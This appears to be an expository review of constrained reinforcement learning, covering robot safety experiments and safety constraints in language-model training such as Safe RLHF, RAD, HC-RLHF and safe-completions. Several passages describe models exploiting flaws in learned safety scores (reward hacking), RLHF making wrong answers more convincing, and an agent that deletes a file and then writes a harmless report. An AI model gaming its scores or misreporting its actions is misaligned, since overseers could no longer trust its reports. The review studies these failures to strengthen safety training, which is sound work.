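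Papers from 2026 report similar problems with the older methods. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian oscillated during training, and it and RCPO, another multiplier method, often exceeded the limit of 25. *SteinGate* (2026) found that the costs of CPO and RCPO stayed near or above the limit, and that agents that track their remaining budget also often exceeded the limit. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violations in fewer than 0.5 per cent of episodes on two navigation tasks, with returns close to the best competing results. On a harder racing-car task, the same method kept violations low but lost reward.

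Each of these three papers introduces a new method and reports that it is safer than older ones. The researchers had every reason to tune their own methods well. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues had less reason to favour any one method in *CRAX* (2026), because they were introducing a faster simulator rather than an algorithm. They trained seven constrained methods on eight tasks, with ten runs of 500 million steps each, and found that none was consistently best. Learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved. They also found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, so the three runs per task in the original Safety Gym comparison were too few.

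### A gradient step that protects the margin

Most of these algorithms correct a violation after it appears. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, develop a method, RSGF-RL, that is meant to prevent violations during training as well. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy network and $\xi$ the direction in which an update moves them. With costs converted to safety values, the robust safe gradient step solves

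$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \xi - \nabla V_r(\theta)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla V_g(\theta)^{\top}\xi \ \ge\ -\alpha\left(V_g(\theta) - b\right) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2$$

and then changes the parameters by $h\xi$, where $h$ is the step size. The update follows the gradient of the task value as closely as the constraint allows. The constraint limits how fast the safety value may fall towards the threshold, much as a control barrier function limits how fast a robot may approach an obstacle. The last term demands more caution for larger steps, because the gradient becomes less accurate further from the current policy.

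Suppose the safety gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between parameters, and $h$ is smaller than both $1/\alpha$ and $\beta/L$. With exact gradients, every update keeps at least a fraction $1-\alpha h$ of the current safety margin. If the walking robot starts on the detour, its margin is 0.05. With $\alpha h = 0.1$, the margin is at least 0.045 after one update, so the robot takes the short route with probability at most 0.05. After ten updates, the margin is at least 0.017 and the probability at most 0.33. The probability can approach 0.5 but never exceed it. CPO may instead use up the whole margin in one update, so any error in its estimates can push the policy over the limit.

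The allowed directions form a ball, and the solution is the point in the ball nearest to the task gradient, which a simple formula gives. If the policy is so unsafe that no direction is allowed, the update follows the safety gradient alone.

### The bound on violations during training

A real algorithm has to estimate the safety value and its gradient from $N$ episodes. Let $\zeta$ be the systematic error in the estimated safety value, $\tilde{\zeta}$ the systematic error in each component of its gradient, and $d$ the number of parameters. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, every policy over the next $K$ updates satisfies

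$$V_g(\theta_t) \ \ge\ b - \left[\zeta + \varepsilon + \frac{\left(\sqrt{d}\,\tilde{\zeta} + \varepsilon\right)^2}{2\alpha\left(\beta - L h_{\max}\right)}\right]$$

with probability at least $1-K\bar{\delta}$. Here $h_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the step size, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed sampling error and $\bar{\delta}$ is the chance that sampling goes wrong in one update. If the first policy is unsafe, its shortfall shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\alpha h$ per update until it reaches roughly this level. A designer who wants no violation at all can raise the threshold by the amount in brackets.

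This guarantee covers every policy during training, whereas some others cover only the final one. It also allows for the biased estimates that PPO and other widely used algorithms produce. The proof applies to limits on the probability of failure as well as limits on total cost. A further result shows that, up to similar errors, training repeatedly comes close to a policy whose task value no small change could improve without reducing safety.

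The number of episodes must be at least

$$N \ \ge\ \frac{2d\tilde{B}^2\ln(4d/\bar{\delta})}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\tilde{B}$ limits the size of each gradient component in a single episode. A second, usually weaker, condition covers the safety value itself. For a network with 100,000 parameters, $\tilde{B}=1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar{\delta} = 0.00001$, the formula asks for about 490 million episodes per update. In one of the humanoid experiments, each update used 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps, which adds up to fewer than 200 full episodes.

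Bias is just as serious a problem. If each component of the gradient were off by only 0.001, $\sqrt{d}\,\tilde{\zeta}$ would be 0.32. The humanoid experiments used $\alpha = 0.00002$ and $\beta = 1$, so the permitted shortfall would be at least 2,500. With their discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted cost of an episode is below 100, so every policy would satisfy the bound.

### Humanoid and drone experiments

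In the experiments, PPO computes each policy update, and the safe gradient step checks whether it satisfies the constraint. If it does, the algorithm applies the update unchanged; otherwise, it substitutes the nearest allowed update. The method therefore works like a safety filter, but on policy updates instead of individual actions.

Mestres and colleagues first tried to constrain the probability of a failure-free episode directly, but learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They switched to a signal that adds nearly 1 for each unsafe step and subtracts a small amount for each safe one. Without discounting, keeping the expected total at or below zero would limit the failure probability to a chosen $\delta$, which was 0.1 for the humanoid. They found that discounting worked better in practice, but it weakens the guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and episodes of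 500 steps, their formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the failure probability, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

A Unitree G1 humanoid robot learned three skills, each with a separate policy. While walking, it had to keep its hips at least 0.67 metres high, limit how far it leaned and keep its centre of pressure between its feet. While squatting, it had to stay above 0.4 metres, and while crawling it had to keep its hips and head below 0.2 metres. Safety was measured as the share of episodes with at least one violation, over five training runs.

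On all three skills, the new method had fewer violations than plain PPO, and in walking it eventually earned a comparable reward. The wider comparison covered only squatting:

| Compared with | Safety of the new method | Task reward of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | better | the same motion learned |
| CPO | better | better |
| PPO-Lagrangian | better | very similar |
| PPO with a well-chosen penalty | similar | similar |

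The last row supports the advocates of penalties. However, Mestres and colleagues found that the right penalty weight depended heavily on the task. They saw no clear way to choose it in advance, so they had to train with several weights to find a good one.

The second robot was a Crazyflie, a small drone that had to fly to changing targets while some obstacles drifted at random and others came straight at it. Here the PPO baseline already had penalties for entering an obstacle's safety margin, for being about to enter it, and for collisions. The new method kept violations low throughout training and achieved a comparable task return, while PPO achieved a higher return but was less safe. Larger penalties made PPO's training unstable, though Mestres and colleagues accept that more careful tuning might have helped.

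They also report that their method's settings needed little tuning on the drone. But $\alpha$ was 0.1 on the drone and 0.00002 on the humanoid, a factor of 5,000. The method replaces the penalty weight with other settings, and the experiments do not show that values chosen for one robot work on another.

Both robots then ran their policies in the real world without further training. The humanoid squatted and crawled within its limits, and the drone avoided obstacles moving toward it. These were demonstrations that did not measure a failure rate, like the earlier humanoid tests of policies trained with a barrier function.

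Mestres and colleagues list the assumptions that their experiments did not meet. The number of episodes and the step size both fell outside the ranges in the proofs. Learned critics, repeated PPO updates on the same data and a missing discount factor in the policy gradient biased the estimates, and the researchers could not bound these biases tightly. They also tightened the height limit in the crawling task from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, while the convergence proof assumes a fixed constraint. They report that safety in practice was much better than their bounds guarantee. The good results are therefore evidence for the algorithm as a practical method, but the theory does not explain them.

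### When average cost and a safety check disagree

A policy can meet its cost limit and still be fragile. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a small wheeled robot that has to cross a simulated arena with eight pillars. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle costs 1, and reaching 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the episode. The paper's method, VIA, constrains conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

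The researchers checked each trained policy at every state along its recorded paths. A verification tool computed a range guaranteed to contain every action the policy could choose if each input were off by up to 0.01. They then simulated nine actions from that range, including its extremes, for one control interval. A state passed if none of the nine led to a collision.

| Method | Training constraint | Collisions | Average cost | States that passed |
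|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | none | 15.0% | not given | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | average cost | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | average cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| CVaR-CPO | worst episodes | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | worst episodes | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

RCPO had the lowest average cost, but VIA had fewer collisions and more states that passed the check. He et al. conclude that average cost alone is a poor guide to safety. However, the difference in average cost is small compared with the standard deviation, which is about 1.5 for both methods. It would take about 800 runs of each policy to reliably distinguish collision rates of 4.0 and 1.7 per cent, but they evaluated each of five trained policies on only ten start and goal positions. The difference in the share of states that passed is clearer.

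The share of states that passed is also an imperfect guide to how often a policy collides. TD3, which had no safety constraint, collided nearly four times as often as RCPO but had more states that passed. Like VIA, CVaR-CPO constrained the worst episodes, but it still collided in 24 per cent of runs, so the form of the constraint alone does not explain VIA's result.

Tests on a real robot, a Clearpath Jackal, exposed the same weakness. Over 500 trials in a matching layout, VIA's collision rate rose from 1.7 to 8.0 per cent, while the share of states that passed the check barely changed (99.1 to 99.2 per cent). The check considers only one control interval at a time and small errors in what the robot observes, not motor delays or a series of individually safe actions that leads to a crash. He and colleagues describe it as a sampled test of robustness, not a proof that the robot will stay safe.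 The check also took 2.5 seconds per state and required a very small network.

The 500 trials are still among the most useful evidence on hardware because they give a failure rate. If the trials were independent, they show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot finishes at least 90 per cent of runs in that layout without a collision, but not that the rate is as high as 95 per cent.

### A test that would separate the methods

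In simulation, training with constraints leads to far fewer violations than training on task reward alone, though no method in the large comparisons is both safe and effective on every task. On hardware, policies trained in simulation have carried out constrained skills, but only the navigation study measured how often they fail. The proofs cover intermediate policies, but only under conditions that large networks do not meet. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore says that physical systems often still need separate safeguards during training and use.

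The squatting experiment shows that penalties and constraints can both produce a safe policy after tuning, but it leaves open which needs less tuning on a new task. Researchers could test this by tuning every method on squatting with the same computing budget, then training on walking and crawling with all settings frozen. A penalty weight that depends on the task should fail this test, while a threshold should pass if its supporters are right that it transfers. The settings of the safe gradient step would also have to transfer.

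For each method, the researchers would train perhaps 20 policies and count how many meet the threshold, because the average can look safe even when a few policies are dangerous. They would run each policy for a thousand new episodes, enough to measure a safety value near 0.95 to within about 0.014. They would also record every violation during training, which matters if the robot is to learn outside a simulator. Finally, they would run the same policies on the real robot often enough to estimate a failure rate.

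## Safety bounds in the training of language models

A simulator can count a robot's falls exactly. When the agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, no sensor can detect whether an answer was harmful. Developers therefore train a second model to predict whether people would judge an answer harmful, and apply the safety threshold to that prediction. The constrained methods need few changes, but how well they protect depends on how accurate the prediction is.

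### Prompts, answers and learned scores

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats writing an answer as a standard decision problem. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word, and the episode ends with a special end token or at a length limit. The current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state.

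Training usually scores an answer only once it is complete, so the whole answer can count as a single action. The training prompts then serve as the starting states, and a policy's value is the average score of its answers to them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a reward model $r(x,y)$ learns to predict their choices for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The standard formula for the probability that people choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

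$$\sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If the first answer scores 2 points higher than the second, people should choose it 88 per cent of the time. This prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change it. Such a shift is harmless when the score is a reward to maximise, but a score compared with a threshold must have a zero with a fixed meaning.

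Training also penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, with weight $\beta$. The penalty keeps the text fluent and the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

### Safe RLHF

A single reward model combines helpfulness and harm in one number. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, and annotators who must choose one answer will resolve the conflict differently. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separated the two judgements and treated safety as a constraint.

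Annotators first labelled each answer as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. This produced two data sets with the same answers but different labels. Agreement between annotators was 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

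The helpfulness data trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness data trained a cost model, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. With the sign reversed, its output is a safety score $g(x,y)$, and training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2)\right) - \log\sigma\left(z_1\,g(x,y_1)\right) - \log\sigma\left(z_2\,g(x,y_2)\right)$$

where $y_1$ is the safer answer of the pair and $z$ is 1 for an answer labelled safe and −1 for one labelled harmful. The first term fits the ranking. The other two fix the zero, because they push the scores of safe answers above it and those of harmful answers below it.

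Dai and colleagues first wrote the requirement as $g(x,y) \ge 0$ for every answer the model might give. They considered this too hard to train with reinforcement learning and replaced it with an average:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[g(x,y)\right] \ge b$$

The threshold $b$ was 0 in the first of three training rounds and 3 in the other two. Later work such as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) allows several learned scores, each with its own minimum.

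Training is primal-dual, with a multiplier that changes by a percentage instead of a fixed amount:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k \exp\left(\alpha\lambda_k\left(b - \hat{V}_g\right)\right)$$

Here $\hat{V}_g$ is a moving average of recent safety scores. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and a shortfall of 5 points, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.22. The same shortfall raises a multiplier of 0.1 by only 2 per cent, so the rule responds slowly after a long safe period has shrunk the multiplier. The policy trains on $(r + \lambda g)/(1+\lambda)$, where dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps a large multiplier from making the updates too big.

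Training started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the data. In each round, they also collected new labels and trained new reward and cost models. According to human annotators, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. In head-to-head comparisons, people also rated the final model higher than the original on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its harmlessness rating rose by 238 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 80 per cent of comparisons.

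Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the safety score, from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. This resembles the video-game result of Roy and colleagues, but theory gives a fixed weight a better chance here than it had with the walking robot. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a fixed $\lambda$ is

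$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda\,g(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. There is only one such policy, so the right weight does single out the right policy. The experiment is therefore evidence that the multiplier finds a good weight more easily than a coarse search does, and not that fixed weights are incapable of the same result.

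Several variants change how developers apply the trade-off. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output during generation.

### How an average hides harmful answers

Suppose a chatbot receives 900 everyday prompts and 100 dangerous ones. Its answers to the everyday prompts each have a safety score of 5, and its answers to the dangerous ones each score −15. The average is

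$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-15) = 3$$

The chatbot meets the threshold of 3 that Dai and colleagues used, although it gives a seriously harmful answer to every dangerous prompt. If needless warnings raised the everyday scores from 5 to 6, the scores on dangerous prompts could fall to −24 and the average would still be 3.

Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. In one of their experiments, they started from a model whose average was already within the limit but whose answers were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer. Their remedy is to count only the harmful part of each score and require

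$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\{g(x,y),\,0\}\right] \ge 0$$

This is RESPO's constraint for robots applied to text, so safe answers cannot offset harmful ones. In the chatbot example, the left-hand side is −1.5, so the model violates the constraint. The training algorithm sorts each batch of answers into safe and unsafe. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness plus the weighted safety score. With this change, the number of unsafe answers fell in the experiment where it had stopped falling under the average constraint. Peng and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B.

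A language model can approach this requirement but not meet it exactly, because its output layer gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. A harmful answer therefore remains possible unless something outside the model blocks it.

Another option is to constrain the whole distribution of scores. In Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, the method, RAD, compares the new model with the starting model at every quantile. Let $S(q)$ be the score below which a share $q$ of the new model's answers fall, and $S_0(q)$ the same for the starting model. The requirement is

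$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{S(q) - S_0(q),\,0\}\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa$$

The weights $w(q)$ let the designer emphasise the worst answers. If all the weight falls on the worst share of answers, the method targets conditional value at risk (CVaR).

The formula adds up improvements and ignores quantiles where the new model is worse. Suppose the best 90 per cent of scores rise by 12 points and the worst 10 per cent fall by 50. With equal weights, the left-hand side is 10.8, which exceeds the $\kappa = 10$ used in the experiments. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the left-hand side is 0. The proof that RAD reduces risk by at least $\kappa$ therefore assumes that no weighted quantile gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that this assumption is typically close to true by the end of training.

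They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on *BeaverTails* (2023), a public data set with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The table shows the share of answers that the learned score rated safe, and a comparison with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. In that comparison, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which answer was less harmful. The remaining cases were ties.

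| Model | Rated safe by the learned score | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

RAD with CVaR weights does better on the learned score, but on HarmBench its lead over Safe RLHF is smaller than the variation between the three training runs. RAD with exponential weights, which also emphasise harmful answers but don't ignore the rest, has a clearer lead. The reward model also scored the CVaR version as less helpful than Safe RLHF.

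Both the rectified constraint and RAD pool the answers to all prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective calculated separately for each prompt from the worst share of possible answers. This protects a user whose prompt is rare, but training maximises the objective without setting a minimum.

### A confidence bound on the learned score

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian framework, with its separate safety test, to learned scores. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate under a deliberately strict constraint, in which the average safety score minus a multiple of its standard deviation must reach the threshold. The candidate then answers prompts reserved for the test, and passes only if

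$$\bar{g} - t\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{m}} \ \ge\ b$$

where $\bar{g}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the average and standard deviation of the $m$ test scores and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution.

Testing a chatbot is much cheaper than testing a robot, so developers can run more tests and use a smaller margin. With 4,000 test answers, a standard deviation of 10 and 90 per cent confidence, the average score has to exceed the threshold by only 0.2.

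In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, HC-RLHF never returned a model that missed the safety threshold, although the permitted failure rate was 10 per cent. If the trials were independent, this would put the true failure rate below 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but they all drew their data from the same pool. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

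A second experiment used a Llama model and thresholds of 0, 4, 7, 9 and 12. Safe RLHF met only the first three, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each result came from a single training run.

The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common after release, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

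A more basic limitation is that an average score of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the labels that fix the zero in Safe RLHF, so the data do not determine the level of the scores for each prompt. The RAD paper also describes training on comparisons alone, and its starting model had an average score of about zero. On that scale, a threshold of zero would require the trained model only to be as safe, on average, as the starting model.

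### Safe-completions

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this binary choice is brittle when the user's intent is unclear. They found that an earlier model, o3, gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request sounded technical, but refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

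Their method judges the answer instead of the request. One reward model gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1 for how well the answer follows OpenAI's written policy, with 0 for a severe or definite violation and intermediate values for borderline ones. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ on the same scale. A refusal can earn helpfulness too, if it explains itself and offers useful alternatives. The reward is the product:

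$$\text{reward} = h \times s$$

The reward is not a formal constraint, although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within the policy's constraints. It has no threshold that a feasible policy must meet and no multiplier that responds to violations. An answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.6$ receives a reward of 0.6, more than a fully compliant answer with $h = 0.5$. A requirement that $s$ be at least 0.9 would rule out the first answer however helpful it was.

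Using the product as the reward also allows some risk of a severe violation. Suppose one approach is perfectly helpful and safe 90 per cent of the time and severely violates the policy the other 10 per cent. Its expected reward is 0.9, which is higher than the 0.8 for an approach that is always safe and has a helpfulness of 0.8. Requiring an average safety score of at least 0.95 would rule out the first approach.

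For small changes, the product of helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ behaves like a weighted sum in which a unit of safety counts as much as $h/s$ units of helpfulness. This weight acts like a Lagrange multiplier but differs from answer to answer, so a violation lowers the reward more in an answer that would otherwise have been very helpful. Because the reward applies to each answer separately, the best answer to one prompt does not depend on how safe the answers to other prompts are, whereas under an average constraint, safe answers to other prompts lower the multiplier and so affect which answer is best.

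Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 per cent of its answers safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30 per cent.

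GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less serious than o3's. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of them carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training. The experiments compare safe-completions only with refusal training, so they do not show whether multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores works better than using the same scores with a constraint.

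### Errors in the score

Constraints, penalties and products all rely on the safety score being right. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.6 per cent of test answers as safe or harmful. In the later rounds, after researchers added prompts designed to defeat the model, it classified about 85 per cent correctly. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds was right 85.8 per cent of the time.

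These errors are large compared with the rate of harm in the final model. If 2.45 per cent of answers are harmful, a score that misclassifies 14 per cent of safe answers and the same share of harmful ones would flag about 16 per cent of all answers, and only about one in seven of those flagged would be harmful. The 2.45 per cent figure is credible because human annotators measured it. The cost model could not have measured it that accurately.

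Some of the errors reflect frequent disagreement among the annotators about safety. More labels would not remove that disagreement, so somebody has to decide whose judgement the threshold should enforce.

Training a language model makes errors in its reward scores worse, because it favours answers whose scores are too high, just as a robot's training favours actions that its safety critic overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of human judges to supply the labels for a second, imperfect reward model. Optimising the imperfect model's score too far can lower the gold-standard score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation leads models to exploit small flaws in a score systematically.

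Safe RLHF is vulnerable to errors in its cost model. Once the average safety score reaches the threshold, the multiplier falls and the incentive to inflate the score further weakens. But the helpfulness reward still favours detailed answers to dangerous questions whenever the cost model mistakenly rates them safe.

The usual defences against reward hacking only partly work. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reviews evidence that a KL penalty can fail when the reward model makes extremely large errors on a few answers, and that several reward models trained together can share the same mistakes. It also cites a finding that RLHF can make incorrect answers more convincing, which would corrupt any human labels collected later.

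### Thresholds against over-optimisation

A threshold can itself guard against these errors if it marks where the learner should stop. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for scores of text quality. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the line's wording matched a reference line, and another measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question.

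They first trained models to maximise one of two scores at a time and tracked an independent evaluation, an average of other measures of text quality and diversity. The evaluation rose and then fell as training increased the score. They call the score's value when the evaluation peaked its proxy point. Because the two scores were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, and they found it by fitting a surface to the results of several runs.

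The proxy points $\theta_i$ then became thresholds. In the most successful version, the model stays as close as possible to the original while each score's value hits its proxy point exactly:

$$\text{minimise } \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^{\pi} = \theta_i \text{ for each score } i$$

A multiplier here can be negative, which pushes a score back down after it overshoots. A second version, which required only $V_i^{\pi} \ge \theta_i$, did slightly worse, possibly because the intent score rose above its proxy point.

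Both versions beat ordinary RLHF that used the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. Training for three times as long harmed ordinary RLHF more than the constrained method. Thresholds 10 per cent higher or lower gave worse results. A third version, which maximised the scores but capped each at its proxy point, was less stable and did not do as well.

Finding a proxy point requires some access to the true evaluation. Moskovitz and colleagues used automatic measures instead of human judgements, on one data set and with two scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model and chose the most conservative proxy point from several runs. For a safety score, this would mean paying people to judge harm at many stages of training, then setting the threshold below the score at which their judgements stop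 improving.

### Learning the constraint itself

Another possibility is to infer constraints from the behaviour of people who respect them. If an expert passes up reward, a constraint may explain why. For example, an operator who always steers the walking robot along the detour gives up 4 points of task reward, which suggests that something about the short route is unacceptable. The main difficulty is that different constraints can explain the same behaviour. If the operator never randomises between the routes, every safety threshold above 0.90 explains the choice equally well. So does a rule against walking on wet floors, if the short route has a wet floor.

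Text demonstrations are even harder to interpret. A person who declines to answer a question may be following a safety rule, may not know the answer, or may just be brief. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would need demonstrations where the person could clearly have given a more helpful answer, in situations that differ in little except whether the suspected rule applies. Demonstrations also contain no examples of the failures the rule is meant to prevent.

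*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes to learn constraints expressed in ordinary language. People could at least read and correct these constraints, which they cannot do with the weights of a cost model. The paper also argues that constrained training teaches a model to follow rules more robustly outside its training data than RLHF does. The Safe RLHF experiments do not establish this, because their constraint relies on a score learned from the same kind of data as the reward.

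The method is harder to apply to language-model agents, which run commands or send messages as well as write text. The experiments described above all score single answers, and Dai and colleagues leave even multi-turn conversations to future work. An agent can delete a file halfway through a task and then write a harmless report. A score for the final message would not reflect the damage, so the safety value would have to cover every action the agent takes, as it does for a robot.

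### Evidence that would connect the score to harm

A bound on the learned score limits harm only to the extent that the score accurately measures harm in the trained model's answers. Let $e$ be the average amount by which the score overstates safety on those answers. If the average learned score is at least $b$, the average true score is at least $b - e$. A larger test set tightens the confidence bound on the learned score but leaves $e$ unchanged. The score's accuracy on the old model's answers is a poor guide to $e$, because training changes the model's answers.

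Developers can estimate $e$ by having people label a random sample of the final model's answers. The reviewers should be people who did not supply the training labels, and some of the prompts should come from new attackers who can adapt to the model. Subtracting an upper confidence bound on $e$ from HC-RLHF's lower bound on the learned score would give a certificate in terms of human judgement, with no other change to the method.

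Training models at several thresholds and having people judge each one would also help. If the score tracks harm, the share of harmful answers should fall as the threshold rises. If the share levels off or rises again, training has passed the point where the safety score is a good proxy for harm. The experiment that raised the threshold from 0 to 12 trained models this way, but it evaluated them with the learned score instead of human judges.

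Rare, severe harms require much larger samples. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is seriously harmful, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 answers and find no seriously harmful ones. They could use the learned score to choose which answers to read first, but would still need to read a random sample of those scored as safe, because some harmful answers may be wrongly scored.

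Human labels also measure real-world harm only indirectly. An answer may break a policy but contain nothing a user couldn't easily find elsewhere, while a harmless-looking answer may supply the missing step in a dangerous plan. The most direct evidence would come from randomly assigning users to models trained at different thresholds, within limits already judged acceptable, and comparing the rates of confirmed misuse and injury.
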